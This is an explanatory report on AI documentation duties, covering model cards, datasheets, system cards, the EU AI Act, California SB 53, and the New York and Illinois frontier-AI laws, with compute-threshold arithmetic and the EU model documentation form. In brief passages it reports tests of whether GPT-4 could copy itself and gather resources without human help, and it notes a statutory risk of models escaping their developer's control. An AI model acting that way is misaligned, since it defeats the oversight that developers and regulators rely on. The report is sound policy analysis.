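# Documentation and transparency for high-risk advanced AI, from training to monitoring

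## What AI documentation is, who reads it, and where it came from

AI documentation is the written record a developer makes about an AI model, covering what data the model learned from, how the developer trained and tested it, how people use it, and what went wrong. Researchers proposed the first standard formats in 2018, and for several years using them was good practice, not a legal requirement. Since 2025, the law has required some of this documentation from companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. Lawmakers in the EU and several US states want these records mainly because frontier models could contribute to large-scale harm, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

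### One model, from data to withdrawal

A company building a general-purpose model first gathers data, such as web pages, licensed books and text written by paid workers. The record of this stage is a datasheet or training-data summary, which covers where the data came from, how staff filtered it and whether the people in it consented to being included.

The company then trains the model, using software that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the data well. Engineers log the design, the hardware, the energy used and the total number of arithmetic steps, counted in FLOP. The company gathers all this in a technical file called the model documentation. Outsiders usually learn nothing at this point. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) argues for telling some of them. Governments that first hear of a powerful model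 from a corporate blog post have to respond in a hurry and may overreact. Early notice would also give outside testers time to prepare.

The developer then fine-tunes the model in a shorter round of training that shapes its behaviour, often by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. The developer repeats this for later versions, and customers may fine-tune their own copies. Each round produces a slightly different model, so the useful record at this stage is a version history that notes what changed.

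Testing produces scores on standard tests and notes from red-teamers, who deliberately attack a model to find its faults. For GPT-4, OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts and began recruiting them in August 2022, the month training finished, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*. A frontier developer today would include such results in a model report, which applies the company's safety framework to one model to justify going ahead with it. The framework sets out the company's standing rules on severe risks and on what it does when a model reaches a dangerous level.

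Staff can use a model inside the company months before any customer sees it, and some models never go on sale. Thieves could still steal the weights, and the model could still damage the company's own systems. A newer type of record, the internal-use risk report, covers these risks. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, has posted a framework text that gives this report its own heading, alongside headings for model reports, updates to them and monitoring after release.

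At release, the developer publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Under California's SB 53 it must also publish a transparency report, and it may use one document for both. While the model is in use, the developer collects logs and monitoring results, and writes an incident report when something goes seriously wrong. After the model is withdrawn, someone should record when the service stopped and what happened to the weights, and keep the earlier files, because an investigator or a court may want them long afterward.

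Real projects are less orderly than this. Fine-tuning a model after release sends it back to testing, and several versions can be at different stages at once.

### Keeping, disclosing and explaining

A company keeps a record by writing something down and storing it, and discloses the record by letting somebody outside the company read it. Companies can keep records that they don't disclose. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), for example, OpenAI declined to give the model's size, its hardware, its training compute or how staff built the dataset, citing both competition and safety, although its engineers presumably had most of this information. A company can also disclose far more to a regulator or a vetted tester than to the public.

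A developer can document a model thoroughly without being able to explain its individual outputs. A bank customer who asks why a model rejected her loan application wants the reasons for that one decision. A document that gives the model's error rate over thousands of applicants doesn't provide them. Some methods attempt to explain individual outputs, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a result. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed short standard summaries for machine-learning models, mentions such methods only as optional additions.

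### Who reads the documents

The reader with the most practical use for documentation is probably the downstream provider, a company that builds another developer's model into its own product and has to decide whether the model suits the job. One of Mitchell and colleagues' sample cards covers a program that detects smiles in photographs, and it includes a warning that the program is not suitable for detecting emotion. A firm planning a mood-tracking app could rule the program out from that warning alone.

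Regulators have to decide where to send their few investigators. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count help with this decision among the main benefits of disclosure to government, since officials can target enforcement when they have a clear view of a developer's conduct. They also want much of the material to be public, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm. Members of the public may use it to decide whether to rely on a model, or whether to seek a remedy after a model has affected them.

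Outside evaluators use the documents to decide what to test again. To do this, they need the exact conditions of the developer's own tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) criticizes public information for rarely including these conditions. The paper also lists as readers insurers and investors, who must price risks they cannot inspect.

The developer's own staff also read the documentation, and they face the biggest decision, whether to release the model. Writing it may help them too. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) asked dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, so that an awkward answer could still change the plan. They opposed automating the process for the same reason.

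*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that hand-written cards are too often incomplete and that people cannot write enough of them, because the sharing platform Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million models and datasets. It provides 2,541 sets of source documents for judging how well AI systems write the cards instead, and reports a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the sources. The disagreement over automating cards is partly about which reader matters. An accurate machine-written card could serve a downstream provider well, but it would not make the developer's staff stop and think.

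### From datasheets to statutes

Gebru and colleagues took the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where every component, however simple, comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics and test results. Datasets had no equivalent. Their questions follow the life of a dataset: why its makers created it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what people should use it for, how they will distribute it, and who maintains it. They stated clearly that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) compared each section of the documentation for public datasets and found that recommended uses were the most complete. The least complete were collection and processing, the stages Gebru and colleagues most wanted people to think about.

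Mitchell and colleagues posted their proposal for documenting models in October 2018 and presented it at a conference in January 2019. It called for a model card of one or two pages, with headings including intended use, test data, performance and ethical concerns. Their main worry was fairness. Commercial face-analysis programs had been found to work much worse for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, and the buyers had no document that could have warned them. Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted performance figures for each group of people, and for combinations such as older women.

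OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, issued in March 2023, still covered bias, but it also covered weapons, cyberattacks and whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a preliminary test and concluded that the model probably could not do this yet. The card also described the system around the model, including use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. Together, the card and the accompanying technical report described at length what the model might do but gave almost no information about how OpenAI had made it.

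Companies then made promises to governments. In July 2023 seven companies agreed at the White House to report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, according to the fact sheet reproduced as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. The full text of the commitments is more specific than the fact sheet. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), calls for a report, including the safety evaluations, on every significant new public release within scope.

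At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu.ai of China, each agreed to publish a safety framework, a commitment the UK government called a world first. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but they are asked to share those details with trusted parties such as their home governments.

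A company that broke these promises risked some embarrassment. Legal requirements followed in 2025. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply that August, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises them. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission received in July, sets out one way to comply. California enacted SB 53 in September, and New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

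### Why a two-page card no longer fits

The original model card was built on assumptions that hold for a simple program like the smile detector. The detector has one task and two possible answers, so four error rates cover the ways it can go wrong. Mitchell and colleagues calculated these rates by age and gender on a public collection of celebrity photographs. A buyer could use the results, which showed that the program's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

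No such figure exists for a general-purpose model. Its developer runs dozens of tests, and each score depends on how the tester worded the prompt, how many worked examples it included and how the tester graded the answers. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and then examined the existing formats. It found that the model card template does not require an author to tie each claimed ability to a particular test, prompt and metric, and has no dedicated place for safety tests.

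They proposed their own format and tried to fill it in for three models using what the developers had published. Their card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, lists eleven tests of ability but names a metric for only five, and its safety section is empty. A better template is useful because it makes gaps like these visible, but it can't supply the missing information.

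The "intended use" heading is also hard to fill in for a general-purpose model. The smile detector's card could list fun applications and describing pictures to blind people, but the developer of a general-purpose model does not know most of what its customers will do with it. The danger of a given ability also depends heavily on who has access and whether anyone is watching for abuse.

Documentation can also go out of date as a system changes. The second sample card that Mitchell and colleagues wrote covers a program that scores online comments for toxicity. Its first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and by version five its makers had largely corrected this. The first card would have misled anyone still relying on it, so Mitchell and colleagues asked for a new card with each release. That is a reasonable rule when releases are occasional and distinct.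 For frontier systems, Brundage and colleagues ask for "living assessments, not stale PDFs". They point out that developers constantly adjust the model and the software around it, while users change their habits, so an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

### Trust but verify

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a model card is only as accurate as its author is honest, and they doubted that any standard format would soon prevent misleading ones. The California Report is largely an attempt to deal with that problem. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, and it came out in June 2025 under the motto "trust but verify".

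Frontier developers know the most about what their models can do and how they might cause harm, and they also have investors to satisfy. Bommasani and colleagues look at two industries where companies were in the same position. Tobacco companies confirmed through their own research that smoking was harmful while paying for public statements that stressed doubt, and the first American regulation, in 1966, required a one-line warning on the packet. Much of the internal evidence came out through lawsuits, which four companies settled in 1998 for an estimated $200 billion or more over 25 years. Researchers at ExxonMobil forecast global warming with 63 to 83% accuracy while the company publicly described such projections as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives, but they argue that the public should not have to depend on companies' motives.

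The law should first get the developer to put its evidence on record, because an auditor cannot check a safety claim that nobody has written down. This step relies on trust, since only the people closest to the technology can write the account. Verification comes afterwards, through independent testing, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm after release.

The obvious objections to disclosure are that it gives away trade secrets, helps attackers and slows companies down. Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency does conflict with secrecy, security and speed, but think the industry has not reached the point where these conflicts are a serious constraint. Companies already produce much of the information for internal purposes, so sharing it takes little extra work, and publishing what competitors already know gives away almost no advantage.

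That argument is persuasive when a company already has a test result in its files. It is less persuasive when nobody has run the test. The comparison with tobacco is also weaker in that case, because cigarette makers hid findings they had, while AI developers may not have the findings at all. The same paper describes current evaluation methods as ad hoc and doubts that developers alone can fully understand the risks of their own models. Where the evidence does not exist yet, a duty to disclose is not enough. Somebody has to produce it, which will cost more than handing over a file, and the record will only be as reliable as the tests.

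## Which systems carry the heavier duties

Producing new evidence about a model is expensive, so lawmakers have tried to require it only from developers whose models could do the most damage. Nobody can measure a model's potential for damage before it exists, so lawmakers use proxies, chiefly the amount of computation used in training, the developer's revenue and the purpose of the finished product. The EU relies mostly on computation and purpose, while the American states rely mostly on computation and revenue.

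### Models and systems in the EU

The AI Act regulates models and systems separately. A model is the trained program, and a system is the product built around it, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. A company may have to produce documents for either or both.

For models, the lowest tier covers most commercial language models. Tech Jacks Solutions, which writes briefings for compliance teams, puts the threshold at 10^23 FLOP for a model that can generate language. Providers in this tier must keep a technical file, which the AI Office can request, and give downstream providers enough information to build the model into their products. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also lists a copyright compliance policy, a published summary of the training content and, for companies based outside the EU, a representative inside it. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025.

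Developers who give their models away are partly exempt. According to the conditions reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online guide to the Act, the licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights along with information on architecture and usage. These developers can skip the technical file and the documents for downstream providers, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary.

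The exemption ends when a model presents systemic risk. That seems right, because published weights don't reveal what the model could help an attacker do, and the developer can't recall them once people have downloaded copies.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives the legal definition of systemic risk, which is a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and can spread at scale through the products built on them. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Companies could not easily tell from this definition whether they were covered, so the Act adds a compute threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative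 training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will. In the same notification, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk, but it has to prove this. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

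The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. According to the European Commission, it can consider test results, the number of users, how easily the model scales and which tools the model can reach. A provider that disagrees must wait six months and bring new reasons before asking for a reassessment.

Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists four duties that providers of models with systemic risk have in addition to all the ordinary ones. They must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find faults; assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect their models against cyberattack.

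Models with systemic risk also can't use the Act's exclusion for internal use, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Other models can fall outside the Act if their developers use them only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

High-risk AI systems are a separate category, defined by the job the system does rather than the size of the model inside it. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of the listed areas. The category also includes AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A hiring tool can be high-risk even if it runs on a tiny model. Even the most capable model isn't a high-risk system until somebody builds it into one. The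 provider of a high-risk system needs its own technical file and risk-management process, and may depend on the model's developer for some of the facts in them.

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI inside regulated products, but in July 2026 the EU postponed both dates through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, which together had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

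The same amendment narrowed the definition of a "safety component", one of the ways a system can qualify as high-risk. A component now counts only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Under this definition, software that stops a lift's doors from closing on a passenger would count, but software that shortens waiting times would not.

### California, New York and Illinois

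California's SB 53 supplied wording that New York and Illinois later adopted almost unchanged. It took effect on January 1, 2026, the date given in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose one) trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run in which it intends to use that much computation. A frontier developer is "large" if its revenue and its affiliates' revenue together exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory owned by a very big company therefore counts as large.

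Compute and revenue settle who has to write documents. What the risk documents must cover depends on the definition of catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
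- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

The law excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to.

SB 53 covers a much narrower set of risks than the EU's definition of systemic risk. Suppose a popular chatbot gave thousands of people slightly wrong medical advice and 60 of them died over a year. SB 53 would not require the developer to assess that risk, because the deaths would not come from a single incident or from any of the behaviours the law lists. The EU definition includes public health, so it might cover the risk, although the provider could argue that the danger was unrelated to the model's most advanced capabilities.

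Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have light duties. They must publish a short transparency report, mostly basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments in the transparency report, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.

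Lawmakers narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a September hearing. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. The committee's staff called the result "very light-touch".

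New York's original RAISE Act, a 2025 law, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation to train frontier models, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how the state then replaced this spending test with California's revenue test. The governor signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

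The New York State Senate's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same compute threshold and definition of catastrophic risk as California. It covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, but exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company is not a frontier developer if it only hosts someone else's model or builds applications on it.

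New York also requires large developers to register, which California doesn't. They must file a statement naming their owners, offices and contacts, renew it every two years and pay a share of the new oversight office's running costs.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and requires a yearly registration statement. Its one substantial addition is an annual independent audit of large developers.

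The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers don't have to publish a framework until January 1, 2028. The audit duty begins on that later date or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever comes last. The transparency report has no such delay, so during 2027 large developers will have to summarize risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. This probably won't matter much in practice, since a developer covered by California's law must already have a framework.

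### Working out which lines a model crosses

Engineers estimate the computation in a training run with a simple approximation:

compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the chunks of text it learns from, each usually a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations each parameter takes part in for each token. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to correct the model takes about four more operations. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the formula counts only the active ones.

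Take a model with 300 billion active parameters (3 × 10^11) and 20 trillion training tokens (2 × 10^13):

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than three times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one. EU law presumes that this model presents systemic risk. In California, New York and Illinois, it isn't a frontier model, so its developer has no duties for it under the three laws, whatever the company's revenue. If the developer raises the active parameters to one trillion (10^12) and keeps the same data, the total becomes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds both thresholds.

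The smaller model crosses 10^25 after about 5.6 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through training. But the two-week period also starts when the developer learns that the model will cross that threshold, and a developer that has planned a run of this size knows this before training begins.

The laws differ slightly on what to count beyond the first training run. The three states count the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. If the developer of the smaller model used another 6.4 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the model would reach the states' threshold. That is nearly twice the computation of the original run, an amount that would once have seemed absurd but is conceivable now that developers rely so heavily on reinforcement learning. The statutes don't specify whether the computation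 a model uses to generate its practice answers counts as training, and in reinforcement learning that can be a large share of the total.

The EU AI Act counts the cumulative compute used to train a model. Under Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, this includes compute for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material written by another AI model), as long as the developer does these to improve the model before release. The state laws don't mention synthetic data, so a developer could get two different compute totals for the same model.

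Another company may do the later training. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, the Commission's rule of thumb is that a company becomes the provider of a modified model if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the smaller model in the example, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than a typical customer would use for fine-tuning.

The American state laws are less clear. They count the original training run together with modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but don't specify whether that model has to be the developer's own. On a literal reading, a company that lightly fine-tuned someone else's 10^26-operation model might become a frontier developer. Legislators probably didn't intend this.

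### Whether the lines are in the right place

The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter doubted that the 10^25 threshold would remain suitable for long. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, the companies behind models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The threshold may have suited the handful of models above it when the Act passed, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed it within a few years.

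One provider can release a dozen models, so hundreds of models need not mean hundreds of providers. The drafters' objection to the fixed threshold still holds. By their reading of the Act, systemic risk concerns capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and those models keep improving while the compute threshold stays at 10^25 floating-point operations. Eventually a company could release an ordinary model and owe the same risk documents as the companies with the most advanced ones. The AI Office would have to read those documents, and the drafters already thought its safety unit needed to grow to 100 people.

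They suggested several remedies, including a higher threshold, a fast and reliable way for providers to contest the presumption, and thresholds that account for capability. The Commission can change the threshold, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A year after the drafters' warning, the consolidated text of July 27, 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25.

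Setting the threshold too low is a tolerable mistake if companies can quickly rebut the presumption it creates. The developer of a harmless model has to do some extra paperwork, whereas a threshold that is too high can leave a dangerous model with no risk file at all. The weak point in the EU's arrangement is that Article 52 treats a successful challenge as exceptional, which made sense for a handful of models but won't if hundreds of them qualify.

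The American threshold is ten times higher, so it is more likely to miss a high-risk model. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. From January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but changing them will require the legislature to pass another law. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power.

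### Compute, revenue, capability or use

SB 53 has a useful checklist for judging a trigger. In its yearly review, the department must consider whether a company can tell before training or release that the law will apply to it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A trigger should also pick out the dangerous models.

Compute works well on the first two points. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the EU's reasoning that training a general-purpose model takes a lot of planning and that the developer allocates the computation in advance. The developer can therefore calculate the total before there is a model to test. Outsiders have more trouble getting the figure because companies often keep it private, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

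Training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and it becomes less reliable as engineers learn to get the same ability from fewer operations. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, makes it less reliable still, because the small model can end up with similar abilities at a fraction of the computation. New York's original act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. The amended act has no such provision, and neither do the laws of California and Illinois. The EU accounts for a little of this by counting the computation used to generate synthetic data toward a model's total, but it does not count the much larger amount used to train the original model.

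Revenue is a decent measure of whether a company can afford to write the documents, but a poor measure of danger. According to SB 53's findings, the aim is to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But a new laboratory could raise several billion dollars from investors and train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations before it had any customers. With no revenue, it would owe only the short transparency report in all three states when it released the model, with no framework and no risk assessment. New York's original test would have put it in the top tier as soon as it had spent $100 million on computation. The amendment made the law worse on this point, although it simplified compliance for companies that would otherwise have faced two different tests.

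Lawmakers care about what a model can do, so the case for using capability as the trigger is strong in principle. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen ought to have a risk file even if it was cheap to train, while an expensive model that couldn't help with anything dangerous might not need one. But developers can't test a model until it is at least partly trained, and the results depend heavily on who tests it and how. A capability trigger also gives developers a reason not to test thoroughly, since a company that runs weak tests could conclude in good faith that the duties don't apply. Capability therefore works better as a second step, after some cruder measure has already obliged the company to run proper tests.

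Use is a good trigger for heavier duties when the danger depends on the setting. The same model may write birthday poems and screen job applicants, and only the applicants need protection from its errors. The number of users also matters, because a fault in a widely used model does more harm, and the Commission can consider that number when it designates a model. But user numbers are available only after release, so they don't help with a model that its developer keeps in-house, which may be the most capable one it has.

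Compute is probably the best first filter of the four because it is available early. Capability evidence should then move models in or out of the heavier tier. The EU's written rules include most of this approach, and the AI Office intends to clarify how it will classify models with systemic risk, drawing on work by the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Revenue makes more sense for deciding how many reports a company must file than for deciding whether it must assess catastrophic risk at all.

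### The duties at each tier

The table gives the main duties under each law. "Large" means revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The EU rows show what the Act itself requires, without the further detail in the Code of Practice.

| Tier | Technical file | Public report | Risk assessment | Internal-use report | Incident report | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | Yes, unless open-source | Training-data summary | No | No | No | No |
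| EU: general-purpose model with systemic risk | Yes, including open-source | Training-data summary | Yes | No separate report | Yes | No yearly audit |
| EU: high-risk AI system (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Yes | Entry in an EU database for many systems | Yes | No | Yes | Conformity check before sale, sometimes by an outside body |
| California, New York, Illinois: frontier developer that is not large | No | Short transparency report | No | No | Yes | No |
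| California, New York: large frontier developer | No | Safety framework and full transparency report | Yes, under its own framework | Yes, normally every three months | Yes | No |
| Illinois: large frontier developer | No | Full transparency report; safety framework from 2028 | Yes, under its own framework | Yes, normally every three months | Yes | Yes, yearly from 2028 |

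## Records of how a model was trained

The Code of Practice includes a template, the *Model Documentation Form*, for the technical file that the AI Act requires for general-purpose models. Companies that sign the Code agree to record all the information listed on the form by the time they put a model on the EU market, though they can use their own layout. Officials and customers can see parts of the file, but the public sees none of it unless the developer chooses to publish it. The public gets a separate summary of the training data, and one company is in court to avoid publishing the similar summary that California requires.

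### What the form asks for, and who receives it

The form has three possible readers: the AI Office, downstream providers, and the national authorities that supervise high-risk systems in each EU country. Checkboxes beside each item show which readers it is for. Downstream providers should receive their items without asking, but the AI Office and national authorities have to request theirs. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, which reproduces this part of the Code, a request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only items that are strictly necessary at the time. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. All officials must keep what they receive confidential.

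The first group of items identifies the model. The developer enters its legal name, the model's unique name, the public versions that the file covers, and the dates of first release anywhere and in the EU. If the developer built the model by modifying someone else's, it names the original, and its file needs to cover only the modification. All three readers get these entries, and officials also get evidence that the model is authentic. This can be a cryptographic hash (a short code calculated from a file that identifies it) if the developer distributes the model's files, or a web address if the model is an online service.

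The form recommends a 20-word description of the architecture for all recipients, plus 100 words on the main design choices for officials only. The developer also lists the kinds of input and output the model handles and the maximum size of each. It gives the AI Office the total number of parameters to at least two significant figures, while national authorities and downstream providers get one of eight ranges, such as 500 billion to 1 trillion.

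Officials receive a list of every channel through which people in the EU can get the model, with links and the level of access each gives. Downstream providers receive a simpler list of the channels open to them. They also learn the type of licence, while officials get a link to the licence itself. If the developer shares extras such as training or test code, it tells the AI Office and downstream providers where to find them.

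Every recipient gets the acceptable use policy and descriptions of the model's intended uses (about 200 words) and the kinds of product it suits (up to 300 words). The developer may describe prohibited uses instead of intended ones, so it can complete the section without stating what the model does well. Only downstream providers get instructions for building the model into a product, including the hardware and software required.

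The description of the training process goes only to officials. The recommended length is 400 words on the stages of training, the methods and what the developer designed the model to optimise for, plus 200 on why the developer made the key choices. This is very short for a process that can occupy hundreds of engineers for many months, so an official who wants to understand how the developer shaped the model's behaviour will probably need to ask more questions.

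All readers learn which media the data includes, which broad sources it came from (web crawling, user data and so on) and how the developer cleaned it. Officials also learn how the developer obtained and selected the data, what subjects and languages it covers, and how the developer checked it for bias and unsuitable material such as child sexual abuse images. The AI Office gets the size of the training, testing and validation data to two significant figures, and national authorities get it to one.

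The developer reports training compute to the AI Office to at least two significant figures, but to national authorities only as an order of magnitude. A national official who reads "10^25" can't tell whether the model barely reached the systemic-risk threshold or used nine times as much. For training time, the AI Office gets the number of days and chip-days, while national authorities get a range such as one to three months.

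Developers report energy use to both sets of officials in megawatt-hours. A developer can enter "N/A" if the company that supplied its hardware won't provide the necessary figures, but should say what is missing. Developers also state on the form how much computation the finished model needs to perform a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. Each developer picks its own task and hardware, so two companies' figures may not be comparable.

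### An adequate entry and an empty one

The example model from the previous section, here named Heron 1, was trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. It has 900 billion parameters and uses 300 billion of them for each token. The table compares entries that would help a reader with entries that complete the form but convey almost nothing.

| Item | Adequate entry | Empty entry | Who receives the adequate entry |
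|---|---|---|---|
| Name and versions | Heron 1; file covers Heron-1-March and Heron-1-June | "Heron" | All three readers |
| Total parameters | 9.0 × 10^11 | "Very large" | AI Office; the others get "500 billion to 1 trillion" |
| Intended uses | Drafting, translation and programming help; not for medical diagnosis or for decisions on hiring or credit | "A wide variety of tasks" | All three readers |
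| Training process | One pass through the text, predicting the next token; fine-tuning on 400,000 written demonstrations; reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems with checkable answers | "State-of-the-art methods" | AI Office and national authorities |
| How data was obtained | Own crawler, January 2023 to June 2025, skipping sites that opted out; public web archives; news licensed from four publishers; user chats, except from users who opted out; text generated by an earlier Heron model | "Public and licensed sources" | AI Office and national authorities |
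| Training data size | 2.0 × 10^13 tokens | "Trillions of tokens" | AI Office; national authorities get 2 × 10^13 |
| Training time | 9 × 10^1 days; 1 × 10^6 Nvidia H100 days | "Several months" | AI Office; national authorities get "1–3 months" |
| Training compute | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, estimated from active parameters and tokens; later stages added less than 1% | "Above 10^25" | AI Office; national authorities get 10^25 |
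| Energy | 3.5 × 10^4 MWh, from metered chip power plus cooling | "N/A", with no reason | AI Office and national authorities |

Numbers are useful partly because an official can check one against another. Dividing Heron's compute by a million chip-days gives about 4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 in the number format developers commonly use for training, so Heron's chips ran at a plausible 40% or so of their maximum. If the developer had entered 3.6 × 10^24 for the compute instead, the same calculation would give 4%, and the official should ask why.

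The same check can mislead, because the form has no box for active parameters. An official who applied the usual compute formula to all 900 billion parameters would get 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the true figure. A careful developer would explain in its 100-word description of the design that only some of the parameters are active.

Real documents also contain empty entries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) examines a data summary for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. One question in the summary was whether Microsoft had trained the model on public data, and the company answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

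### Keeping the file current and intact

Developers must update the file when the facts change, including when they release a new version of the same model, and keep the old versions of the file until ten years after the model went on the market. If Heron 1 went on sale in the EU on March 1, 2026, its developer could delete the old versions in March 2036. That would be about eight years after a withdrawal in 2028, but only about a year after one in 2035. In California, developers that redact their published SB 53 documents must keep the unredacted versions for five years, according to Silberman and Craig (2025), in *California Enacts the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53)*.

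The Code also tells signatories to control the quality and integrity of the file and protect it from "unintended alterations". It encourages them to follow established protocols and technical standards but doesn't prescribe any tools. In *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025), a set of documentation templates for the AI Act, each version of a document is left unedited, so anyone can reconstruct what the company had on record on a given date.

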